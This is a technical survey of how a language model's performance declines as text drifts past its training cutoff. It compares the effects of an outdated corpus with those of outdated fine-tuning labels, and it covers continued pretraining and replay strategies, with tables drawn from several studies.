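*TimeLMs* (2022) had already found signs of the asymmetry that Thomas and colleagues found, a larger loss on newer text than on older text. It trained a series of models on Twitter posts up to successive dates. Perplexity rose by almost 10% after one year, and most models lost more performance on later posts than on earlier ones. But the later models had trained on more posts from more periods, which could produce the asymmetry by itself. Training each model on the same amount of text from a single year removes that confound.

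One plausible cause is that a crawl from 2022 contains old pages that are still online and new pages about the events of 2014, while a crawl from 2014 contains nothing about 2022. Another possibility is that text from later crawls is simply better training material, whatever year the model is tested on. To see how the two get mixed up, suppose that the loss is a sum of three parts:

```
L(s,t) = a(s) + b(t) + d(s,t)

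a(s)    how poor year s's text is as general training material
b(t)    how hard year t's text is to predict
d(s,t)  the penalty for the mismatch in dates, zero when s = t

ΔL(s,t)            = a(s) − a(t) + d(s,t)
ΔL(s,t) + ΔL(t,s)  = d(s,t) + d(t,s)
```

Subtracting L(t,t) removes the effect of the test year's difficulty, but not the effect of differences in quality between the two years' training text. If later text is better training material, then a(s) is larger than a(t) when s is earlier than t. This raises the forward excess loss and lowers the backward one, even if the mismatch penalty is the same in both directions. The grid alone is therefore not enough to tell whether a difference between forward and backward excess loss comes from the quality of the training text or from the mismatch penalty.

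Adding the forward and backward entries for a pair of years cancels the quality terms, so the sum measures distance in time more reliably than either entry alone. In the invented grid, the entries for 2014 and 2022 add up to 0.30 + 0.14 = 0.44 nats, an average mismatch of 0.22 nats per direction.

Some evidence counts against better training text as the explanation. Thomas and colleagues found that the quality scores supplied with the three corpora stayed fairly level over the years. But later documents are longer and come from more websites, and either change could improve training without affecting a quality score. The forward loss affects anyone who uses a model on newer text, but its cause remains uncertain.

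### How large the loss is on web text

For magnitudes, the most useful experiment is by Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, who worked with 114 monthly crawls from May 2013 to July 2024. They pretrained a series of seven models from scratch, about two years apart, each on all the crawls up to its date. For every month, they took the newest model in the series at that point and tested it on all the later months. The reference was a model of the same size trained on all 114 crawls. These were the averages for models of 3 billion parameters:

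| Test text | Extra loss on later text, nats per token | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation of PyTorch, a machine-learning library | 0.196 | 22% |
| All web text in the crawls | 0.163 | 18% |
| News sites in the crawls | 0.107 | 11% |
| Wikipedia pages in the crawls | 0.066 | 7% |
| Documentation of NumPy, an older numerical library | 0.015 | 2% |

The averages cover every pairing of a month with a later month, so the typical gap is more than three years. They are also per token, while the 2021 figures are per word. English has very roughly 1.3 tokens per word, so 0.163 nats per token is about 0.21 nats per word.

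The earlier models in the series trained on fewer tokens than the reference, as few as half, so part of the loss might come from less training rather than older text. This part seems small, because the same models matched the reference to within 0.003 nats on months before their cutoffs.

That near-zero figure is also why the backward loss in the 2026 grid should not worry most users. Thomas and colleagues trained each of their models on text from one year. A deployed model is trained on text from many years, and Li and colleagues' series suggests that it loses almost nothing on web text from earlier years that its corpus covers. Backward loss becomes a practical problem when the text is older than the years for which the corpus has a useful amount of text.

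Tripling the size of the model did not reduce the forward loss. The extra loss on all web text was 0.154 nats with 1 billion parameters and 0.163 with 3 billion, each measured against a reference model of the same size. Together with the 2021 result, this makes it unlikely that moderately larger models would solve the problem, although both studies used models far smaller than the largest current ones.

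The variation in loss between kinds of text is as important as the average loss. PyTorch appeared in 2016, after the cutoffs of the earliest models in the series, while NumPy dates from 1995. On answers from a mathematics question site, the older models did slightly better than the reference. Li and colleagues found that crawls from before February 2016 were the most useful training text for those answers. The reference trained on all the crawls, so it got less of this text. A single figure for the loss after three years could therefore be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, depending on the text.

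### Measuring it with models that already exist

Few people can pretrain a control. They can, however, take two existing models with different corpus time windows and cancel the unwanted terms in the same way as in the grid. Suppose, in an invented case, that an organisation has been using model A, whose corpus ends in 2023, and can also download model B, which is larger and has a corpus that ends in 2026. It collects trade-press articles from 2022 and from 2026 and computes the average loss of both models on both sets:

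```
                          2022 articles   2026 articles
model A (ends 2023)            2.40            2.62
model B (ends 2026)            2.10            2.20
A minus B                      0.30            0.42

estimated loss from dates = 0.42 − 0.30 = 0.12 nats
```

Model A's loss rises by 0.22 on the newer articles. Model B's loss rises by 0.10 even though its corpus covers both years, so the newer articles are harder. Model A is also worse than model B on the 2022 articles, which both corpora cover, and this difference reflects general ability. Subtracting model B's rise from model A's removes both effects and leaves 0.12 as the estimated effect of the training dates. The estimate assumes that the difference in general ability is the same on both sets of articles, which is less safe the further apart the two models are in size. Two models from the same family make a better pair.

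The choice of test text affects the answer, too:

- Both sets should come from the same publications, in the same proportions, with passages of equal length. If model B is better at legal prose and the 2026 set has more of it, the estimate will absorb the difference.
- The two models should share a vocabulary. Otherwise the loss has to be per word or per byte.
- Seasons have an effect. Nylund and colleagues fine-tuned small models on single months of news and tested them on 58 different months. On its own month, a model's perplexity was 4.4% below the average of all the models. On the same calendar month of another year it was almost exactly average, and on other months 0.8% above. The effect is small, but comparing December with December avoids it.
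- Test articles that are also in a model's training text will lower its loss. Li and colleagues did not remove duplicates across months, so they repeated their evaluation on test sets from which they had deleted text that also occurred in the matching month's training text, and the relative losses hardly changed. A test set of well-known articles that other websites have copied is riskier.

### When the corpus drifts and the language does not

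The excess loss can reflect changes in the mix of web pages as well as changes in language, because most of these experiments use web crawls, whose mix of pages changes over time. *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks* (2021) makes the general point that separating the effect of time from other differences between two samples of text requires careful experimental design.

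Thomas and colleagues measured the size of the drift with embedding models, programs that turn each document into a list of numbers so that documents with similar content get similar numbers. They tracked the average position of each year's documents. Within a single corpus, this average moved about as far as the distance between DCLM and Nemotron-CC in 2013, and half as far as the distance between FineWeb and DCLM. Two crawls from different years can thus differ as much as two corpora that different teams built with different filters. The documents stayed about as spread out as before, so the drift was not simply an increase in variety.

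Part of the movement comes from Common Crawl's decisions about which pages to collect. Common Crawl (2017) announced wider coverage for its January crawl, then made more changes. For the April crawl, it ranked the websites it had found by how well connected they were, and added 390 million addresses close to the home pages of the top 16 million. About 56% of the April addresses had also been in the March crawl. By October, the overlap with the previous month was down to about 3%, according to Sebastian Nagel's (2017) announcement on Common Crawl's mailing list.

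The training corpora reflect these decisions. Li and colleagues found that the shares of Wikipedia and news pages in their crawls dropped sharply in 2017. A model trained on the 2015 crawl has a higher loss on the 2019 crawl partly because the later crawl contains more text from other kinds of sites.

Machine-written text also complicates measurements on text from after 2022. Language models tend to choose probable words, so their output is often easy for another language model to predict. A growing share of it would lower the raw loss on recent text, which could hide the ageing of an older model. Subtracting L(t,t) corrects for text that is easier for all models, but the excess loss still includes the older model's extra loss on text in a style that barely existed when it was trained.

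Holding the source fixed gives a better idea of how much of the loss comes from changes in what people write. Li and colleagues found that the extra loss was about a third lower on news sites than on the crawls as a whole, and about 60% lower on Wikipedia. Encyclopaedia articles may also change more slowly than other prose, so we cannot attribute the whole difference to changes in the mix of sites. The mix of outlets in a news collection also changes, as outlets open, close and publish more than they used to.

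Which figure to use depends on where the new text will come from. A company that wants to search the open web with an older model should expect the full loss, including the part that comes from new kinds of sites. For a company whose text is complaints sent through the same web form every year, figures from a single source are a better guide, because only the customers' words and subjects change.

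## Judging whether the loss affects a task, and whether fine-tuning removes it

A model can predict newer text less well and still perform a task about as well as before. Agarwal and Nenkova, in *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks*, cite earlier work on Reddit posts in which large changes in perplexity led to only small changes in performance on a classification task. An excess loss on raw text is therefore a warning that task performance may have dropped, which can be checked by scoring the model on the task itself.

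### When the input contains the answer

Lazaridou and colleagues tested how outdated training text affects two kinds of question answering. Closed-book questions come with no supporting text, so the model has to answer from what it learned in training. On closed-book questions about government officials, models did much worse as their training text got older. In reading comprehension, where the model answers from a passage it is given, the outdated model and the up-to-date control had the same F1 score, 0.47.

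Copying probably explains the difference. In one of the news collections, the outdated model's perplexity on newly common words was about 695 at a word's first mention in an article. At the second mention, it was 76 if the first was still in the model's context and about 2,700 if it was not. A supplied passage serves as the first mention, so the model can repeat a name that did not appear in its training text.

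Many tasks fall between these two. A model that sorts tweets by their author's party has the tweet as input, but it also needs some idea of what each party was talking about that year. Fine-tuning can teach the model this, but the labelled examples also have dates, so a fine-tuned model can be out of date because its pretraining corpus is old, because its labels are old, or both.

### A yearly rate of decline

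Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, measured the effect of old labels. They wrote S(t'→t) for the score of a model with labels from period t' on a test from period t, and defined

```
D(t'→t) = −[ S(t'→t) − S(t→t) ] × sign(t' − t)
```

The bracket is negative when labels from the wrong period do worse than labels from the right one. Multiplying by the sign makes D negative for labels older than the test and positive for newer ones, so a decline on both sides of the test period becomes a single rising line. The slope of the best-fitting line is the temporal degradation for that test period, and averaging over test periods gives one number for the task. An invented example:

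```
tested on 2016, labels from    2012   2014   2016   2018
accuracy (%)                     80     85     90     86
D                               −10     −5      0     +4

slope = 2.35 accuracy points per year
```

The single slope hides the direction. In the example, older labels cost 2.5 points a year and newer ones cost 2.

Luu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on eight tasks, using the same number of examples from each period. Predicting the party of a tweet's author had the steepest slope, 7.72 points of F1, and the score fell by as much as 40 points over five years. Predicting the star rating of a restaurant review had a slope of 0.26, and the score fell by about one point over the same span.

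Part of the drop in performance on the party task came from a change in the balance of party labels rather than a change in language. In 2015, Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one, and by 2020 the ratio had reversed. A classifier that has learned to predict "Republican" when a tweet is ambiguous will make more mistakes on the 2020 tweets, even if it handles the newer language well.

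### Separating the age of the corpus from the age of the labels

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues built versions of the C4 corpus that ended in 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, and pretrained a model with 1.5 billion parameters from scratch on each. For five of Luu and colleagues' tasks, they then fine-tuned every model separately on the labels from each period and tested each fine-tuned version on every period.

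Each score therefore has three dates, one each for the corpus, the labels and the test. To isolate the effect of the corpus, the team compared only models with the same labels and test. The slopes below are in points per year. The last column comes from a second set of models with only 20 million parameters.

| Task | Old labels, 1.5B model | Old corpus, 1.5B model | Old corpus, 20M model |
|---|---|---|---|
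| Publisher of a news article | 5.63 | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| Party of a tweet's author | 4.93 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Summary of a news article | 2.91 | 0.73 | −0.31 |
| Type of a name in a tweet | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| Conference that published an AI paper | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Mean | 2.84 | 0.41 | 0.08 |

The means need careful interpretation because they mix units. Four tasks use accuracy in per cent, while summarisation uses Rouge-L, which scores the longest sequence of words that a summary shares with a reference. Without summarisation, the mean loss is 2.83 accuracy points a year for old labels and 0.33 for an old corpus. Summarisation scores mostly ran from about 14 to 40, so a yearly loss of 0.73 is proportionally larger there than 0.59 is on the publisher task, where accuracy was often above 80%. The summarisation slope is also the noisiest of the five corpus slopes for the large model,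 with a correlation of 0.45 between the gap in years and the loss.

The full score tables make the comparison concrete. These are accuracies on the party task for tweets from 2021:

| | Labels from 2009–2013 | Labels from 2020–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus ending in 2013 | 67.2% | 91.9% |
| Corpus ending in 2022 | 69.0% | 93.8% |

New labels added about 25 points and a newer corpus about 2. With new labels, the newer corpus cut the error rate from 8.1% to 6.2%, a reduction of nearly a quarter. On tweets from 2020, however, the newer corpus added only 0.2 points with the same labels, so testing on a single year can overstate or understate the benefit of a newer corpus.

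Longpre and colleagues concluded that substantial fine-tuning doesn't remove the loss from an old corpus. Models did worse on tests from after their corpus ended and also on tests from long before it, though that decline was less steep. On news from 2012, with labels from 2012, the 2013 model identified the publisher 94.6% of the time and the 2022 model 90.4%. The loss on older text may partly reflect a poorer corpus, because the team also found that the measured quality of the crawled text declined in later versions.

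The results on the bottom two tasks are somewhat suspect because the 1.5B model's published scores on them rise and fall together across all six test years. For one pairing of corpus and labels, the first three scores are 98.0, 97.7 and 94.6 for names in tweets and 98.7, 97.5 and 95.6 for AI papers. A match this close is odd for such different tasks, and the tables may contain an error. The evidence that corpus dates have a lasting effect is stronger for the two news tasks and the party task.

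For the 20-million-parameter models, an old corpus made almost no difference on average, while old labels lowered performance nearly as much as they did for the large ones (2.36 points). Longpre and colleagues suggest that small models lack the capacity to pick up subtle signs of when a text was written. Results from two sizes so far apart can suggest a trend but can't show the size at which it starts.

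### Studies that found little to recover

If an old corpus causes the loss, continued pretraining on text from the test period should repair it. Luu and colleagues tested this by continuing GPT-2's pretraining on unlabelled text from either the earliest or the latest period of each collection, then fine-tuning the result. The table gives F1 scores on the latest period for the two tasks with the clearest results. The second task is to classify terms in computer-science abstracts, for example as a method or a metric.

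| Test | Labels | No extra text | Extra text, earliest period | Extra text, latest period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party of author, 2020 | 2015 | 48.4 | 47.5 | 50.8 |
| Party of author, 2020 | 2020 | 78.0 | 76.9 | 78.3 |
| Scientific terms, 2010–2016 | 1980–1999 | 57.2 | 66.4 | 66.8 |
| Scientific terms, 2010–2016 | 2010–2016 | 72.5 | 75.0 | 76.0 |

On the party task, new labels raised the score by almost 30 points, while continued pretraining on new unlabelled text raised it by at most 2.4. On the scientific-terms task, continued pretraining helped a good deal, but text from the 1980s and 1990s helped nearly as much as recent text. The model seems to have needed more scientific writing, largely regardless of its date. Luu and colleagues advise against using continued pretraining in place of labels from the right period.

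In *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models*, Ushio and Camacho-Collados (2024) tested ten existing models whose pretraining text ended at various dates between February 2019 and December 2022. They fine-tuned each model twice on each of five Twitter tasks, once using only labelled tweets from before the test period and once using the same number of labelled tweets, including some from the test period.

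Leaving out the newer tweets lowered scores by an average of 4.5 points on hate speech, 2.4 on finding and classifying names, and 1.7 on deciding whether a name in a tweet referred to a given thing. It lowered scores by 0.8 on sorting by topic and did not lower them on sentiment. The errors that newer labels fixed often depended on knowing who somebody was. For example, the model had to decide whether "Priya" in one tweet meant an Indian actress. The tweet was about a character in a television serial then on air, so the correct answer was no. Adding newer labels corrected the model's answer in all 30 runs.

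If recent pretraining text could replace newer labels, models whose pretraining covered the test period should have gained less from those labels. They gained 3.5% on names, against 3.8% for the other models, but on topics they gained more (2.0% against 0.6%). Ushio and Camacho-Collados concluded that recent pretraining text doesn't solve the problem. However, their measure compares each model with itself, so it would not detect the benefit of a newer corpus that raised a model's score equally in both runs.

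Agarwal and Nenkova chose four tasks whose correct labels don't change with time: finding names in tweets, restoring capital letters, judging product reviews, and sorting newspaper articles by section. They separated two questions that other studies had tended to merge, namely whether a fixed model gets worse on later text and whether newer labels would improve it. The answers often differ. For RoBERTa, a 2019 model, these were the scores:

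| Task | Oldest labels, next period | Oldest labels, last period | Newest labels, last period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names in tweets | 67.5 | 77.8 | 80.0 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 69.9 | 73.9 | 78.9 |
| Capital letters | 97.5 | 94.4 | 95.6 |
| Newspaper section | 84.2 | 78.2 | 86.6 |

The old model did better on later text in the tasks involving names and reviews, and training it on newer labels improved it further. Scores can rise because the test got easier. For instance, Twitter raised its character limit in late 2017, so tweets became longer and contained more names.

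Pretraining also protected against decline. The score of a model that started from random word representations fell from 59.7 to 48.0 on newspaper sections. Agarwal and Nenkova infer that the dates of the pretraining text matter less than its amount or the model's design. They concede that most of their pretraining corpora overlapped with the test years, but note that scores rose even with older representations whose pretraining text ended before the last reviews were written.

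### Why the findings differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the dates of the training and test text each study used. RoBERTa's training text ran to early 2019, and the newspaper articles it sorted were from 1987 to 2004. Luu and colleagues' news tests ended in 2016, and Longpre and colleagues list GPT-2's corpus as reaching 2019. In these tests, neither model faced text newer than its training text, so there was little loss for training on newer text to fix. By contrast, Longpre and colleagues tested their oldest model, whose corpus stopped in 2013, on tweets from as late as 2021.

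The measured loss can also depend on how researchers train the models. When they adapt one existing model to two periods, the two versions share nearly all of their training. Pretraining a model from scratch for each period changes the whole corpus, so an effect of the dates is more likely to appear, but it also changes other features of the crawl, such as its mix of sites.

The two studies found effects of similar size but drew different conclusions. In Luu and colleagues' study, GPT-2 with labels from 2020 did 1.4 points better on the party task after extra text from 2020 than after extra text from 2015. Longpre and colleagues' slope for an old corpus on that task is 0.28 points a year, or 1.4 points over five years. The exact match is luck, since one figure is an F1 score and the other an accuracy, but both studies put the effect at a point or two over five years. Luu and colleagues called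 this small compared with the 30 points from new labels, while Longpre and colleagues compared it with zero and called it persistent.

An effect of this size is easy to miss over a short gap. Ushio and Camacho-Collados's topic test has 1,679 tweets, so at an accuracy between 80% and 90%, the standard error from sampling the test tweets is roughly 0.7 to 1.0 points. Based on Longpre and colleagues' accuracy slopes, a corpus that is two years too old should lower accuracy by about 0.7 points. Testing all the models on the same tweets reduces the noise, but with differences this small, failing to detect a loss is only weak evidence that there is none.

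Part of the loss from using old labels comes from changes in how common each label is. Ushio and Camacho-Collados found that hateful tweets were rarer in the older labels. When they gave both training sets the same proportions, the gain from newer labels fell from 5.2% to 3.1%. Extra unlabelled text can't show a model how common each label has become, so correcting for this requires new labels, or at least a fresh estimate of the proportions. The hate-speech test was also unusually narrow. Its tweets all date from eleven days in March 2015, and many of the hateful ones are about contestants on a cooking show, so the 4.5-point loss may be due more to that show than to the passage of time.

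The effect of model size is harder to assess. Agarwal and Nenkova's models had between 65 and 355 million parameters, which puts them between the two sizes Longpre and colleagues tested. The effect of corpus dates may be only starting to appear at those sizes. Among Agarwal and Nenkova's models, the larger ones mostly gained less from newer labels. If both trends continued, the date of the corpus would matter more for large models and the date of the labels less, but neither study tested models anywhere near today's size.

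Fine-tuning data can also hide the effect of the corpus date. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) describes a series of models with successive cutoffs, all fine-tuned to follow instructions on the same set of examples from before 1999. In an earlier study without this fine-tuning, the model whose cutoff matched the test period was clearly better at interpreting financial news, but its advantage shrank after the fine-tuning. The proposed explanation is that the shared set of old examples pulled every model towards the same period. Nobody has tested this directly, but it is a reason to check the dates of instruction data too.

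For a model of this generation, fine-tuning on recent labeled data recovers most of the performance lost over time on a volatile task. An old pretraining corpus still lowers performance by perhaps a few tenths of a point per year. That loss is negligible after one year, but would reach about two to seven points after ten if it kept growing at the same rate.

### Current models on dated tasks

These experiments used models with at most 1.5 billion parameters and fine-tuned them for every task. Many users now prompt a much larger, instruction-tuned model without fine-tuning it. Thomas and colleagues tested this approach in October 2026 with 13 open-weight models of 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They ran six of the models a second time in a mode that writes out reasoning before answering, for a total of 19 configurations. The models had no web access or other tools.

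The twelve datasets cover dates between 1999 and 2025, and most require professional judgements, such as identifying the technical field of a patent, the severity of a software flaw, or the paper that a masked citation refers to. Scores changed with the date of the example, but in no consistent direction. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, tested on two of the datasets, scored lower on later examples when matching citations but higher on later examples when answering closed-book questions drawn from news of 2007 to 2020.

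Neither trend measures misalignment, because this evaluation had no control model. The web may simply contain more text about 2020 than about 2010. In the citation task, the model chooses among all the papers an article cites, so longer reference lists would make the task harder whatever the model's training dates. Thomas and colleagues also ran two Gemma 3 models on Reddit posts from 2012 to 2019 that paired an image with a true or misleading title. Scores rose substantially with the year of the post, even though every post predates the models' August 2024 cutoff.

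A benchmark's answers can also go out of date. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) reports that a considerable share of the items in five widely used factuality tests are outdated. A model with a newer corpus may give the current answer and be marked wrong, so anyone comparing an old model with a new one on an old test should first check the dates of the reference answers.

Newer labels still help with a larger model. Thomas and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to name the weakness behind a software flaw, using a fixed number of labelled examples drawn either from all earlier years or only from the most recent one. Recent examples gave higher average accuracy on the following year's data in all 20 combinations of year and number of examples, by 2.6 points on average. Someone who can pay for only a few hundred labels should probably label recent text.

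### Predicting next year's score

Thomas and colleagues asked how well a score pooled over all past years predicts performance in the next period, compared with simply reusing the latest score. An invented example shows how the two can come apart:

```
accuracy by year:      2021: 70   2022: 72   2023: 75   2024: 79   2025: 80

pooled forecast for 2025  = (70 + 72 + 75 + 79) / 4 = 74    error 6 points
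latest-score forecast     = 79                              error 1 point
```

If scores jumped about at random from year to year, the pooled average would win, because averaging cancels noise. Across the 19 models and 12 datasets, the latest score won, so the changes are mostly gradual. These were the average errors, in points:

| Forecast | Next year | Next month |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all past scores | 3.1 | 2.2 |
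| Latest score | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Chronos-2, a general forecasting model | 1.9 | 1.3 |

For yearly forecasts, using the latest score as the forecast cut the error by 35%, and the more complex Chronos-2 was only slightly better at 37%. Monthly scores are noisier because they rest on fewer examples, and for these Chronos-2 cut the error by 38%, compared with only 20% for the latest score. Older scores gave worse forecasts, and the largest errors grew fastest as the scores got older.

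The same pattern was stronger in coding. Thomas and colleagues used the results of 28 models on LiveCodeBench, a growing collection of programming problems, for problems from May 2023 to April 2025. Using the latest month's score instead of the average of all past months cut the error by 45%. The cut was 49% when they kept only months after each model's training cutoff, so the advantage doesn't depend on models having seen the older problems.

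A pooled average can also lead to the wrong choice of model. On a task that assigns papers to subject categories from their titles, Llama 3.1 70B had the highest pooled average for all eleven target years, but Qwen3 32B with written reasoning was the best model in ten of them. Old results from before Qwen3 overtook Llama dominated the average. Across all the datasets, yearly forecasts that took account of time roughly halved the number of model choices that lost more than two points.

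The latest score was worse than the pooled average at identifying the best model from one month to the next. Much of its advantage elsewhere came from correcting errors common to every model, such as those caused by a month of hard questions, and these corrections don't change the ranking.

Users benefit from keeping the date of every test example and reporting the score by year. A new model's developers may give one score for a benchmark that spans a decade, but a user whose documents are from this year needs the score on the newest examples.

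### Events after the cutoff

Predicting events is an extreme case, because the answer didn't exist when the corpus was completed. *Is Your LLM Outdated?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced FreshBench, a test made of questions with fixed answer options, such as which range a president's approval rating would fall into on a given day. The paper compared each model's accuracy on questions from before and after that model's release.

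The November 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 0.66 on questions from before its release. In the five two-month periods from November 2023, it scored 0.45, 0.39, 0.36, 0.47 and 0.43. Llama 2 7B scored 0.27 on questions from before its release and between 0.18 and 0.33 on later ones. Zhu and colleagues concluded that stronger models tend to decline faster.

A simpler explanation is that a model may remember how events before its cutoff turned out but has to forecast later ones. A strong model remembers more outcomes, so its scores can drop further. GPT-4's scores fit this explanation, since they fell at once and then moved up and down with no steady trend. If the model's grasp of the world had gradually decayed, they would have kept falling.

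Zhu and colleagues' design makes the size of the drop uncertain. They divided past from future at the release date, but a model's training text often ends many months earlier. Questions from those months count as the past even though the model can't have read about them, which lowers the "before" score and understates the drop. They also didn't control for how hard each period's questions were. Thomas and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Zhang and Stadie, which found that the drop after a cutoff depends on how the benchmark was built.

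A cleaner design compares two versions of one model on events that neither could have read about. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) does this with questions from web pages published after the models' newest training text. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each possible answer.

| Model | Original | After continued pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.531 | 0.524 |
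| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.493 | 0.542 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.477 | 0.500 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.494 | 0.522 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.463 | 0.522 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.504 | 0.521 |

Five of the six models improved, and the average gain across all six was 0.028. Recall can't account for the improvement, so *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* attributes it to knowledge and reasoning better matched to the period. Newer text seems to make these small models slightly better at forecasting, but they still do it poorly. Every score is close to 0.5, which is about what guessing would score on evenly balanced yes-or-no questions.

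### Features that predict a large loss

A task with none of these features can probably stay on an older model. Each feature that applies is a reason to label some recent examples and compare scores by year.

- The model has to supply a fact that changes over time, and the prompt doesn't contain it. Office-holders, prices, product versions and legal limits are typical.
- The right label depends on knowing who or what a name refers to, as it does when a television character shares a name with an actress.
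- The proportions of the labels shift. Counting the labels in a few hundred recent examples will reveal this before any model runs.
- The text follows the news closely. Political tweets and news articles age much faster than restaurant reviews.
- The labelled examples are several years old. On volatile tasks this costs more than an old corpus does, and it is usually cheaper to fix.
- The text is five or more years newer than the corpus. Over shorter gaps, the effect of the corpus on a fine-tuned classifier may be too small for an ordinary test set to detect.
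- The output is prose and the score rewards particular wording, as in news summaries, where an old corpus cost the most in proportion to the score.
- The task asks for the outcome of events after the cutoff. Accuracy on earlier events is then no guide, because the model may have been remembering the answers.

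## Training further on newer text

When an old pretraining corpus lowers a model's performance and newer labeled data hasn't fixed the problem, the direct fix is to continue pretraining on text written since the corpus ended. This needs no labels and starts from weights that already work. The main risk is forgetting, because gradient steps that fit the weights to new text can make the model worse on older text. Developers have to choose how much new text to use, how much old text to replay, how large the gradient steps should be, and when to train a new model from scratch instead.

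### Learning from each article as it arrives

Lazaridou and colleagues tried a very light version of this in 2021. They ran their outdated model on the test articles from 2018 and 2019 in date order. After the model predicted each stretch of text, they updated it with a few steps of gradient descent on that text. Researchers had already used this technique, called dynamic evaluation, but mostly within a single document to help a model adapt to the topic.

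On the WMT news collection, perplexity on words that had recently become common, such as "Novichok", fell from 110 to 66. At the first mention of such a word in an article, it fell from 695 to 357, presumably because earlier articles had already contained the word. Over all words, perplexity fell only from 22.45 to 22.17, which closes about a fifth of the gap to the up-to-date control. The updated model improved much more on scientific abstracts, where it overtook the control after about one week of new abstracts.

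The team also tried updating only some of the weights. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model, and a bias term is a constant that a layer adds to its output.

| Weights updated | Number of weights | WMT news | Larger news collection | Scientific abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22.45 | 21.33 | 23.07 |
| Embeddings only | 52 million | 22.32 | 21.21 | 22.27 |
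| Bias terms only | 198,000 | 22.16 | 20.96 | 21.24 |
| All | 287 million | 22.17 | 20.72 | 20.98 |
| Up-to-date control, no updates | | 21.11 | 18.38 | 21.38 |

Updating only the bias terms, fewer than 0.1% of the weights, did nearly as well as updating all the weights. Updating only the embeddings helped much less, although one would expect the model to store new vocabulary there. This fits the earlier finding that much of the loss comes from familiar words in unfamiliar combinations.

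Dynamic evaluation didn't stop the model's performance on news from worsening as the articles got newer. It also raised the model's perplexity on text from before the update period, which the team called catastrophic forgetting.

### How much new text

The largest public test of repeated updating is the TiC-LM benchmark, the source of the web-text losses given earlier. Li and colleagues used it to imitate a developer who receives the 114 Common Crawl snapshots one at a time. They filtered each snapshot separately and removed duplicates only within it, so that later text could not affect which earlier text was kept. They pretrained a 3-billion-parameter model on 110 billion tokens from the first snapshot, then updated it 113 times with a fixed number of tokens each time.

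The smaller of the two runs used 220 billion tokens in total, of which 110 billion were split across 113 updates, or about 0.97 billion per update. The larger run used 440 billion, of which 330 billion were split across its 113 updates, or about 2.92 billion per update. The larger run's updates took about 4,500 Nvidia H100 chip-hours in total, or roughly 40 per update.

The table gives the average extra loss, in nats per token, relative to the same reference model as before. The columns cover web text from months before the model's latest update, from the month of that update, and from later months. "Half replay" means half of each update was old text.

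| Method | Tokens per update | Older months | Same month | Later months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 0.97 billion | 0.072 | 0.027 | 0.161 |
| No replay | 2.92 billion | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| Half replay | 0.97 billion | 0.024 | 0.042 | 0.167 |
| Half replay | 2.92 billion | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.151 |

A negative number means that the updated model beat the reference, which is possible because the reference trained on only 220 billion tokens. Without replay, tripling the size of the updates improved the model on current text but slightly increased forgetting. With half replay, larger updates helped in every column. Training on more new text is therefore safest when the amount of old text grows with it.

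None of these choices had much effect on the loss in later months, which stayed between 0.145 and 0.167 nats. A good update therefore brings a model up to date but barely slows its later decline on newer text. The supply of text did not limit the updates. After filtering, each snapshot held between 100 and 500 billion tokens, and even the larger updates used less than 3% of that.

Updating a model on a single subject takes far less text than updating it on the whole web. Thomas and colleagues continued pretraining their 411-million-parameter models on 1.6 million tokens of either biomedical text from PubMed or papers from arXiv, an online archive of scientific manuscripts. That is about 0.02% of the text each model had already trained on. They drew the tokens from one year at a time and measured the loss on the following year's text.

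Further training on five-year-old text gave worse results than training on text from the current year at every cutoff, in both subjects. The newest year was always the best choice for PubMed, but it was best in only 12 of 18 cases for arXiv. When the team instead picked whichever year's text gave the best result on current arXiv papers, the average shortfall from the best possible choice fell by 87%. The arXiv exceptions resemble a result from Luu and colleagues, whose model gained almost as much on scientific terms from old abstracts as from new ones.

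### How much old text to replay

Li and colleagues describe replay with one number, α, the share of an update's tokens that comes from the newest month. The earlier months divide the rest equally:

```
B    tokens in one update
t    number of months available so far

newest month         α × B
each earlier month   (1 − α) × B / (t − 1)
```

They concentrated on two settings. One keeps α at 1/2 throughout. The other sets α to 1/t, which gives every month the same number of tokens, as a fresh training run on all the months would. At month 100 of the smaller run, the two compare as follows:

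```
B = 110 billion / 113 ≈ 973 million tokens

α = 1/2      newest month                    ≈ 487 million
             each of the 99 earlier months   487 million / 99 ≈ 4.9 million

α = 1/100    newest month                    ≈ 9.7 million
             each of the 99 earlier months   ≈ 9.7 million
```

The second setting sounds fair, but by month 100 it leaves only 1% of the update for new text. The effect appears when the share varies and everything else stays fixed. These are average extra losses on web text for the smaller run:

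| α (share of new text) | Older months | Same month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no replay) | 0.072 | 0.027 |
| 0.9 | 0.039 | 0.029 |
| 0.7 | 0.028 | 0.035 |
| 0.5 | 0.024 | 0.042 |
| 0.3 | 0.022 | 0.052 |
| 0.1 | 0.022 | 0.066 |
| 1/t | 0.023 | 0.074 |

Using old text for a tenth of the update cut forgetting almost in half and raised loss on the current month by 0.002 nats. Once new text made up less than about half of the update, replaying more old text barely helped on older months and made the model noticeably worse on new ones. The team recommends making half of the update or slightly more new text, as a default for someone who doesn't know how people will use the model.

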